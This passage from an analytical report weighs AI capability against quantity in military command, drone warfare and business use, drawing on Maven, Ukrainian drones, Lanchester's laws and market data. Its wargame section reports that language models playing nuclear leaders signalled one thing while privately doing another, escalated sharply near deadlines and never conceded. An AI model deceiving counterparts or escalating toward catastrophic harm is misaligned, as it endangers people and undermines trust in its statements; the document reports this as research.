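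The hundredfold saving comes from a study in which Probasco and her team interviewed people involved in the project and observed one exercise, not from a controlled trial. The new cell also had direct access to satellite data and used a digital system instead of manual procedures, so not all of the saving came from the AI. The retired colonel who founded the Maven project told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Software that only put the data in one place would therefore have freed most of their day.

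The corps achieved this with 2023 technology, which suggests that an army can gain a great deal from AI well behind today's frontier. The one hint of what more capable models add comes from an anonymous official quoted by CSIS, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that large language models had made it another five times faster. Nobody has published the measurements behind this claim, and it concerns the speed of targeting rather than the quality of the targets.

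Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually let units make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work, each would make one decision every 72 seconds. The United States used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran, and on the first day an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, American intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. A more capable system might have detected the conflict between an old map and recent images, but only if it had the images and someone had set it to check for such conflicts.

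### Language models in wargames

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Leaving out the three games in which a model played itself, the results were:

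| Model | Open-ended games (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) | All games (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best record, even though it was about seven months older than the other two models. The ranking also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage of it. When there was a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and beat opponents that had predicted restraint based on its earlier moves. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12, but it interpreted GPT-5.2's caution as weakness and lost.

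Good forecasting didn't guarantee victory either. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's actions were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000. GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate, with an average error of 97 points, but it lost all four of those games.

The experiment included very few games. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the particular scenarios they came with. The models also came from different companies, and he didn't choose them to represent a stronger and a weaker side. The experiment shows differences in how readily models take risks more clearly than differences in capability. Payne saw similar behaviour in an earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by older models in repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma.

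The games also suggest that running one model many times may be of limited value. The menu included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. More runs would probably have produced more variations on escalation and few, if any, concessions. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that points to a similar bias, in which language models acted much more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

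Neither the wargames nor the Air Force trials tested quality against numbers directly. Such a test would pit one frontier model against a team of cheaper models with the same total budget, over hundreds of games.

### Whether machines can supply the judgement

An economic argument suggests that a better model may matter less in command than it seems to. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a column of trucks is carrying ammunition. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable in order to destroy the ammunition. When prediction gets cheaper, good data and human judgement become more valuable because they are used with it, just as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

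They expect AI to take over logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, and people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and goals are disputed. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people and machines need to work together. Automation is most dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may attack the wrong target with high confidence. An enemy can also respond to a good prediction machine by changing the problem. On this view, an army with better data and better-educated officers could defeat one with a better model.

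But a more general system could supply the judgement too. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 about machine learning as a prediction tool, which they explicitly distinguished from AGI. They also accept that a machine can apply human judgement when a commander can specify it in advance. A capable language model could go much further, using a commander's stated aims and past decisions to predict what the commander would want in a situation nobody had foreseen. Much of the judgement would then become prediction.

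The reply seems right about much of a staff officer's work. It is weaker on data, because a better model can draw more from the reports that arrive but cannot recover one that nobody sent. Greater ability also does not settle what a government is willing to fight for. In the wargames, the models differed in how readily they escalated, so a government that delegated these judgements could end up with a tolerance for risk that it never chose.

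A capability lead has a limited effect on command if people keep supplying the judgement. It matters more if machines can supply it, because judgement is the step where extra copies of a weaker system help least.

### Carrying out the plan

Faster planning shortens only the planning stage of an operation. Suppose staff need 16 minutes to prepare a strike, the commander needs ten to decide, and the aircraft take two hours to arrive. Cutting the 16 minutes to eight seconds shortens the whole process by 11 percent. A planner ten times faster than that would save about seven more seconds.

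The war with Iran shows a gap between planning strikes and sustaining them. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Al-Monitor (2026). Maven presumably hadn't become slower at finding targets, so the decline may reflect limits on aircraft and munitions or a shortage of targets still worth hitting. When a force can strike only 400 targets a day, a system that proposes 10,000 helps only if someone has the judgement to pick the right 400.

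Commanders also have to trust the system enough to benefit from its speed, but not so much that they approve its errors. A lieutenant in the third DASH trial began as a sceptic and came to see the tools' output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Klare quotes a Chatham House researcher's concern that human approval of targets could become a formality.

Finally, a new model has to reach military planners. Claude was the only large language model in Maven when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official said he couldn't easily switch on other models, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. A country may therefore have the best model months before its commanders can use it. In the meantime, a rival could plan better with a weaker model that already has access to the rival's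 own military data.

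## Numbers and quality on the battlefield

Numbers can matter more in battle than in planning. How much more depends on how many units on each side can shoot at the same time. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two simple cases with equations.

### Lanchester's laws

Suppose one side has $A$ units that each destroy $a$ enemy units per hour, and the other has $B$ units that each destroy $b$. If every unit can see a target and aim at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

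$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-aA$$

Multiplying the first equation by $aA$ and the second by $bB$ makes their right-hand sides equal. It follows that

$$aA^2-bB^2=\text{constant}$$

Under the square law, a side's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers. If 100 units with four times the quality fight 300 ordinary ones, the strengths are $4\times100^2=40{,}000$ and $300^2=90{,}000$, so the 300 win, with $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$ left. At first the better units destroy four enemies for every three they lose, but their losses are a much larger share of their force.

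The linear law covers unaimed fire, such as artillery shelling a wood. Shells hit more often when there are more targets, so each side's losses depend on both numbers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-bAB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-aAB$$

Now $aA-bB$ stays constant, and a side's strength is its quality times its number of units. A series of one-to-one fights gives the same result. The 100 better units lose one unit for every four they destroy, so they lose 75 while destroying all 300 and win with 25 left.

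The substitution ratio for the same units is therefore 2 under the square law and 4 under the linear law. If an ordinary unit costs a tenth as much as a better one, the better one must be 100 times as effective to be worth its price under the square law, but only 10 times as effective under the linear law.

Tactics can change these results. If the 100 better units could fight the 300 ordinary ones 100 at a time, they would win even under the square law, with 50 left. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, concludes that the side with more units should engage with all of them at once, and that the side with better units should prevent this. He also shows that a mixed force's strength is its average quality times the square of its total number of units, if the enemy spreads its fire evenly. Adding 100 ordinary units to the 100 better ones raises their strength from 40,000 to 100,000,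 enough to beat the 300. Adding 100 harmless decoys instead would still double the original 40,000, because the decoys would draw half of the enemy's fire.

Both laws leave out terrain, supplies, range and morale. They also assume that units fight until one side is gone, while real armies usually retreat or surrender well before that. Both laws fit recorded battles poorly. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) reviews research in which neither law explained the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and none of the classical laws consistently fitted the tank battle of Kursk. The square law fitted the 1950 campaign from Inchon to Seoul poorly unless analysts divided the campaign into smaller engagements.

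Some researchers instead estimate the exponent on numbers from data. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of many battles, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. That would make numbers matter even less than under the linear law.

| Assumption | Exponent on numbers | Ordinary units that match 100 of fourfold quality | Result of 100 against 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 200 | The 300 win with 224 left |
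| Linear law | 1 | 400 | The 100 win with 25 left |
| Hartley's estimate | 0.7 | 725 | The 100 win with 33 left |

The best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular battle. The laws are more useful for showing which conditions favor numbers. A large force gets the full benefit of its size only if most of its units can find targets.

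### Why weapons carry weaker AI

Frontier models run on racks of chips in data centres. A small drone only has room for a circuit board, and its battery also has to power the motors. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, so each strike would also destroy an expensive chip. A drone could send its video to a data centre and wait for instructions, but hills block radio signals and the enemy jams them.

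CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes how Ukrainian companies work within these limits. They train small models on small datasets and run them on cheap chips. One company's guidance module, a camera and a small computer, costs $50 to $100 and fits the most common first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Once the pilot chooses a target and flips a switch, the module tracks the target and flies the final approach. A jammer near the target makes little difference because the pilot no longer has to steer.

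Small models may also be better at some of this work. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry found that several small models, each trained on one kind of footage, recognised equipment much more accurately than a single general model. The finding comes from field experience rather than a controlled test, and the general model may not have been close to the frontier.

### What simple guidance changed in Ukraine

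Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them first-person-view (FPV) drones. According to CSIS, guidance for the final approach raised the strike success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so units often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

If a drone costs $500 (an assumed price) and a $100 module raises its hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, the average cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. Each drone flies only once, so the expected number of hits is the number of drones times the hit rate. Making drones five times as accurate therefore adds as many expected hits as building five times as many.

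These hit rates come from soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules, and a "hit" can mean striking a tank somewhere other than its weak point. But other estimates are similar. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that average pilots hit 15–20 percent of the time, elite pilots up to 70–75 percent, and AI-guided drones more than 80 percent. CSIS estimates that skilled pilots hit only 30–50 percent of the time. By either account, a soldier with perhaps half an hour's training and a cheap module can hit at least as often as an elite pilot.

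AI-guided drones were still rare then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the year's production. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this would increase killing power at least twelvefold. That estimate looks too high, because if half the drones became three or four times as accurate and the total stayed the same, hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

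AI drones also have limits. Two manufacturers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles moving at 64 and 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. Both armies also use decoys and camouflage. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone running the same model, so developers have to keep retraining their models.

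Russia and Ukraine both now field drones that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting. CSIS found that either side could copy the other's hardware within weeks, although encryption made the software harder to copy.

### The cost of interceptors

Cheap weapons can also win by exhausting an expensive defence. Public estimates put an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone at roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and an American Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. A defender who fires one interceptor at one drone therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. According to WWSG's *Iran Is Teaching Us Something About the American War Machine*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre has argued that cheap precision weapons are weakening the advantage of even the strongest militaries.

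The price ratio overstates the problem when the target being defended is valuable. Firing a $4 million missile to save a $500 million radar is worth the money, and a rich country can afford many exchanges in which it spends more than a poor opponent. Running out of interceptors is a worse problem. A base with 100 interceptors that never miss can stop an attack by 90 drones, but if 150 arrive, 50 will get through.

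Defenders can use cheap AI too. Ukraine's Zvook network listens for drones and missiles with microphones that cost about $500 per station, and covers around 20,000 square kilometres. Software identifies the type of threat from its sound, usually within 12 seconds, with false alarms in 1.6 percent of cases. Many Ukrainian radars can stay off until Zvook detects something, so they don't reveal their positions. Defenders still need interceptors to shoot the threats down, but equally cheap ones could remove most of the attacker's price advantage. One Ukrainian company plans small "sentry" drones that would take off by themselves and ram incoming drones.

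### Precise mass and the American programmes

Horowitz calls this kind of warfare "precise mass". Accurate weapons used to be expensive, so countries had to choose between a few of them and many inaccurate ones. He argues that AI, better manufacturing and the spread of guidance technology have largely removed that trade-off. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he cites Ukraine, the Red Sea and the fighting between Israel and Iran as proof that the character of war has changed. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) add that even weak powers can now afford many precise weapons.

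Precise mass doesn't require drones to cooperate. Horowitz told Schneider that one person might oversee 50 weapons that each find their own way over the last two kilometres. An army might prefer that the weapons not communicate, because the enemy could jam or hack their signals.

The United States has struggled to buy cheap, precise systems in large numbers. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Officials wanted them to supplement expensive systems such as aircraft carriers, and the mixed-force calculation also suggests that cheap units add the most in that role. The Pentagon sought or obtained about $1 billion for the programme over three budget years. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to a former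 official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

Officials told MeriTalk that they had thousands more on contract. Supporters also say Replicator improved how the Pentagon buys new technology (The Washington Times, 2025). But some of the chosen systems were unreliable, too expensive or still only concepts, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Responsible Statecraft summarises. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once. A more capable AI might help with the software, but it wouldn't by itself make overpriced drones cheaper.

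The comparison with Ukraine's 2 million drones isn't quite fair, because a war in the Pacific would need drones with much longer range. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. At a March 2026 hearing, a senator said this group would lead on larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance would handle small FPV drones (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). PureSource News reports that the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group for 2027, up from $226 million. If that figure is right, money is no longer the main obstacle.

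### Skill and the people who fight

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that numbers and technology are both overrated, and that battles depend mostly on force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Skilled armies spread out, use cover, move in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy to suppress them, and hold reserves behind the front. Biddle argues that armies had learned these methods by 1918 in response to machine guns and artillery, and that the methods still protect troops against much newer weapons. On this view, better technology mainly helps against armies that lack these skills.

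Biddle applied the argument to the Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He wrote that the coalition's technology was important, but that it produced such a lopsided result because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. US Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses. This weakens Aschenbrenner's use of the war, because a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons might achieve much less against a skilled army.

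Troops who hide and spread out force the enemy to fire without aiming. In Lanchester's equations, this moves the battle from the square law towards the linear law, so having many attackers is less of an advantage.

Drones with cameras make it harder to hide, and it's unclear how far that undermines Biddle's argument. In 2023 he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that losses in Ukraine resembled those of the world wars, but AI-guided drones became common only later. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems and too little in human mass. Ukraine itself wants to replace soldiers with machines, largely because Russia has more soldiers.

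### What a far more capable AI could add

Once 75 percent of drones hit their targets, even perfect guidance would add only a third more hits, the same gain as building a third more drones. The big improvement came from the first cheap module. A more capable AI would be worth more if enemy countermeasures kept lowering the hit rate, because it could help developers retrain the small models faster.

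The larger gains would come from different weapons. Horowitz accepts that an AGI equivalent to "10,000 Einsteins" could bring breakthroughs in materials, batteries and sensors. Aircraft might become harder to detect, laser weapons might become practical, and submarines might no longer be able to hide. If one side has a weapon that the other can't hit at all, the substitution ratio is infinite. Horowitz doubts that anyone can predict which breakthroughs would come first, and he worries that US companies could lead in AI while the US government adopts it more slowly than China's.

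A frontier model could also coordinate cheap weapons without running on them. Ukraine's long-range drones already follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid Russian air defences, and one operator described plans of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. A model in a headquarters could prepare thousands of such plans before launch, when jamming doesn't matter, and time the drones to reach a weak point together. In Lanchester's terms, this would concentrate the attacker's force and split the defender's. Coordination during the attack is harder, and at the time of the CSIS study Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms of drones that make decisions together.

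### Industry and the slow spread of AI

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses almost everywhere. They argue that such technologies change military power through many separate improvements and through more productive factories. Both take decades, because armies have to reorganise and train people as well as buy equipment.

Inventors had practical dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't transform manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. If AI follows the same schedule from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

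Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but by 1914 its army had so little communications equipment and expertise that the Germans could follow its detailed marching orders. Russia lost the Battle of Tannenberg, where the Germans captured 100,000 men. Russia had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign companies for important components. It did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, so general backwardness doesn't fully explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe conclude that, for AI, a wide supply of ordinary engineers matters more to an army than star researchers or the most advanced technology.

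Electricity is a single case, as they acknowledge, and software spreads faster than wiring. When a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, Zvook's developers collect enough recordings of it in about a week, then update every station remotely. But Zvook and the guidance modules are single applications, like the military searchlights that came early in electrification. Armies as a whole could still change much more slowly, even though these applications succeeded quickly.

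An army that adopts AI quickly still needs factories. Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BAT reconnaissance drones from the American company Shield AI after one found a Russian air defence battery and guided a rocket strike to it. The company could build 120 a year, so the order equalled at least 20 months of production. Guidance software also cannot replace missing parts such as motors, and China has banned the sale of important drone components to Ukraine.

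Suppose one country builds 100,000 attack drones a year with a 90 percent hit rate, and its rival builds a million with a 20 percent hit rate. The first can expect 90,000 hits and the second 200,000. Perfect guidance would raise the first country's total to only 100,000. To catch up, it would need its AI to help build a different kind of weapon or many more factories.

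## Economic uses: what buyers pay for and what raises output

The money for more factories and weapons comes from the rest of the economy, where businesses use AI for ordinary work such as answering customers, writing software and processing documents. These businesses can choose between models at very different prices. Some economic theories predict that businesses will pay far more for slightly better AI, and others that better AI will hardly raise their output.

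### When a little more quality is worth a lot

In a 1981 article on superstars, the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two reasons why the best performers and professionals earn so much more than people who are nearly as good. First, several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent one. A patient can't make up for an average surgeon by hiring a second one. Second, some technologies let one person serve a huge audience at little extra cost, as recording does for singers. The best singer can then take most of the market with only a small advantage in talent.

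AI only partly fits the second part of the theory. A company trains a model once and can sell it to everyone, but each answer uses chips and electricity. Li Di, a Chinese AI entrepreneur quoted in 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026), says this makes selling AI more like renting out cloud computing than selling an app. A lab that runs short of chips has to raise prices or turn customers away, which leaves part of the market to weaker models.

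Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, mentioned earlier, also implies that the best-run firms should pay the most for the best AI. Suppose a product worth $1 million needs ten tasks, and one mistake ruins it. If a firm does each of the other nine tasks right 99 percent of the time, raising the tenth from 90 to 99 percent adds about $82,000 to the product's expected value. If it does each of the other nine right only 90 percent of the time, the same improvement adds about $35,000.

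Weak-link models, which the economist Charles Jones and others have developed, are less favourable to a brilliant system. They treat output as limited by the tasks that go worst or slowest. In a simple version, a firm needs every task in fixed proportions and moves freed-up staff to the remaining tasks. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the firm's output is multiplied by 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

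If AI makes 30 percent of the work ten times as fast, output rises by 37 percent. If it made that 30 percent infinitely fast, output would rise by only 43 percent. A system that was three times as fast as people but covered half the work would raise output by 50 percent.

Under Kremer's theory, getting 10 percent better at one task always raises expected output by 10 percent. In a weak-link model, each further improvement to the same task adds less. A capability lead is therefore worth little in such a model if it means doing the same tasks better, but can be worth a lot if it means doing tasks weaker systems can't do at all.

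### Which uses need the best models

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined what businesses buy, using data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell AI services.

How much capability people bought depended heavily on what they used it for. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much weaker ones. At least nine-tenths of all tokens came from models much less capable than the best available.

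But buyers also switched to better models as prices fell. In the study's 2026 version, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, half of all tokens came from models with an intelligence score below 0.30 in January 2025. By the end of the year, that median had risen to 0.44. The average price per token hardly changed over roughly the same period. Buyers could have paid much less for the old quality, but many evidently spent the savings on something better.

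Demirer and colleagues also used daily price changes among companies that host the same model to estimate how users respond to price. The elasticity was just above one, so a company that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 10 percent more tokens and takes in about the same revenue. The estimate doesn't measure how many customers would switch from a strong model to a weak one at a given price, which would be more useful for comparing quality with quantity.

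Benchmark scores explain only some of these choices. In 2025, open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same score, yet they supplied less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Buyers may have chosen closed models for reliability, security or skills that the benchmarks missed, so we can't assume they paid the whole premium for capability.

Buyers on some platforms have since moved heavily towards open-weight models. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* cites a finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that these models handled 72 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2026 but received only 27 percent of the spending. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* reports a similar split on Vercel's rival platform. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7 percent at the end of 2025 to more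 than 71 percent in September, when they received about 23 percent of estimated spending.

These figures imply that closed models cost about seven times as much per token on OpenRouter and eight times as much on Vercel. A buyer who pays that much more presumably expects the lower-priced model to cost more per completed task, counting extra tokens, failed attempts and checking, or to fail altogether. Some buyers are also just used to a particular model. Buyers on these platforms spend most of their money on expensive models, although cheap models handle most of the volume.

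Both platforms attract people who like to compare models, so their data probably overstates how far companies in general have switched. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in large businesses. An engineer at the consulting firm PwC told Kulp that many clients were asking about them but that he hadn't seen them used at scale.

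Cost may change that. Of 500 executives at large companies in Capgemini's survey, 59 percent said AI spending had significantly exceeded their expectations or budgets, by 24 percent on average. Nearly 60 percent planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Half said they would keep closed models for tasks hard enough to justify the cost. Capgemini is paid to help companies install AI, so it gains if they rearrange their systems.

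The first tasks that companies move to cheaper models are mostly routine. According to Inc. Russia, a co-founder of Fireworks AI told a conference in November that companies can often handle customer enquiries, sort documents and extract information without a flagship model. He described companies that launch a product with an expensive model to reduce technical risk, then adapt a cheaper one as they grow. With 10,000 to 100,000 users, monthly AI bills can reach $10,000 to $100,000. Fireworks hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but it also warns that errors and repeated requests can wipe out the savings on tokens.

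Some users save money by moving to a cheaper model from the same company. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites Vercel data showing that OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026, while the value of those tokens at published prices grew only about 15 percent. The average token was about 40 percent cheaper. A lab can keep its customers but lose much of the income from its best model.

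A brief lead doesn't seem to win many customers from rivals. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes evidence that new models rarely take demand from other developers' models. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly replaced its older ones. More than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their requests to one model. The most popular model still changed every few months, perhaps more because of new uses than because customers switched developers.

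### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic's revenue seems to strongly support the superstar theory. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Hong Kong-listed Chinese companies that sell cheaper models, published results for the same six months.

| Company | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Compared with a year earlier | Loss as a share of revenue |
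|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | 14 times | 4% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | about $142 million | 5 times | 206% |
| MiniMax | $117 million | 3.8 times | 251% |

Anthropic's revenue was about 63 times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The companies' losses are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's is an operating loss and the other two are adjusted net losses. Both Chinese companies make money on the models they sell before counting research and other overheads. MiniMax (2026) reports a gross margin of 17.9 percent, and Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* gives 26.4 percent for Zhipu. Zhipu's research and development alone cost more than twice its revenue.

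A gap of 63 to 1 is very large for companies whose models are only months apart on many tests. Factors other than model quality may also contribute. Anthropic has more chips and sells through the big American cloud companies, and Chinese competitors have been cutting prices, as The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* notes. The comparison also leaves out Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which don't report comparable figures for model sales.

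The gap has probably narrowed since. Zhipu reported annual recurring revenue of $1.6 billion at the end of August, and MiniMax reported $800 million that month. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion at the end of July, about 27 times their combined figure. These figures are projections from recent sales, and companies calculate them differently. Anthropic's had reached $81 billion by 31 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, which attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. So at least part of Anthropic's revenue comes from programming, the use where Demirer and colleagues found buyers closest to the frontier.

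Revenue is a poor measure of what a model adds to the economy. On OpenRouter, more than 20 companies host some open-weight models, and their competition pushes prices down. If a task is worth $10 to a business and a cheap model does it for 10 cents, the business keeps $9.90. If only one lab's model can do another $10 task and the lab charges $6, the business keeps $4. The lab earns 60 times as much as the cheap model's provider, although both models created about the same value. People who download a model and run it on their own computers may pay its developer nothing.

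The frontier labs may also miss out on large gains. Peterson describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo carried them out. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that the project cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40 percent. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has disclosed any royalty for OpenAI.

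Peterson also calculated what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify the prices investors paid in the spring of 2026. If investors want a 15 percent return and the companies eventually keep 25 percent of revenue as cash, their combined revenue would need to reach $2.79 trillion a year after ten years. If investors accept a 10 percent return and the companies keep 40 percent, $733 billion would be enough. If the world then spent $5 trillion a year on AI software and services, the two companies would need 56 percent of it in the first case and 15 percent in the second. In the first case, about three-quarters of the value comes from cash they earn after the tenth year. Investors betting on model sales need the companies to hold a strong position for much longer than any lead has lasted so far.

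### What happens after firms adopt AI

Surveys of firms show widespread use of AI and small effects, but they don't separate frontier models from cheaper ones.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey of businesses from November 2025 to January 2026. In the survey, 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in at least one part of their business. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it. Of all the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

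Surveys of executives give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 percent of firms used AI, and the Atlanta Fed (2026) puts the share at 78 percent for US firms. The Census survey counts many small businesses, which probably explains part of the difference. Despite this widespread use, the executives reported little effect on productivity or jobs so far. American executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 2.25 percent over the next three years, or about 0.75 percent a year.

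A weak-link economic model predicts small effects like these when firms use AI for only a few functions. A better AI model wouldn't necessarily help much. Economists at an MIT workshop summarised by MIT FutureTech instead stressed fixed costs, the money a firm spends to automate a task before AI handles any cases.

A firm might process 10,000 insurance claims a year at $10 each and need to spend $200,000 on new software and training before AI could do the work. It would recover that money in 2.2 years with a strong model at $1 per claim and in 2.0 years with a weak model at 10 cents, so the tenfold difference in price would hardly affect the decision.

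A firm with a million claims a year would save $900,000 by choosing the weak model. But if that model made mistakes in an extra 2 percent of claims, and each cost $50 to fix, the extra mistakes would cost $1 million. High volume makes both price and errors matter more to a buyer, and which matters more depends on the job.

The labs are now paying for some of this preparation. Peterson notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers build AI into their work. Anthropic has one of the best models, but it evidently thinks that customers need help to use it. Demirer and colleagues reached a similar view in the 2026 version of their study, where they describe the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" in all but a few industries (quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*).

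Usage figures from the labs can't show whether firms get more done. According to Peterson, OpenAI reports that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. OpenAI has an interest in reporting growth, and the increase may mean much more work, longer answers or more failed attempts. Researchers could test model quality directly by giving similar teams different models for several months and comparing what they finish.

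### The case for spreading AI widely

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues from history that countries gain more from the wide use of general-purpose technologies such as electricity than from dominating new industries and collecting the profits while their lead lasts. In his account, the larger gains go to countries that train many ordinary engineers and connect them with businesses. He is disputing the common view that countries rise by dominating new industries.

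His first case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. France had excellent scientists and engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, yet the United States became the leading economic power, partly because its manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many people expected it to overtake the United States as a whole, but American businesses adopted computing more widely, helped by a much larger supply of trained programmers.

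Three cases leave many other explanations possible, such as the size of the American market, but they do show that leading an important industry isn't enough by itself. None of them involved a technology that could also do the work of the engineers who spread it.

Horowitz and Kahn apply a similar argument to American policy. According to AllMind's summary, their case rests partly on a forecast that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon. They wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and models have since become much more capable, so that forecast is now less secure. Their advice could still be right if adoption remains slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AGI is not a useful milestone because AI's effects will depend on its long-term spread (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

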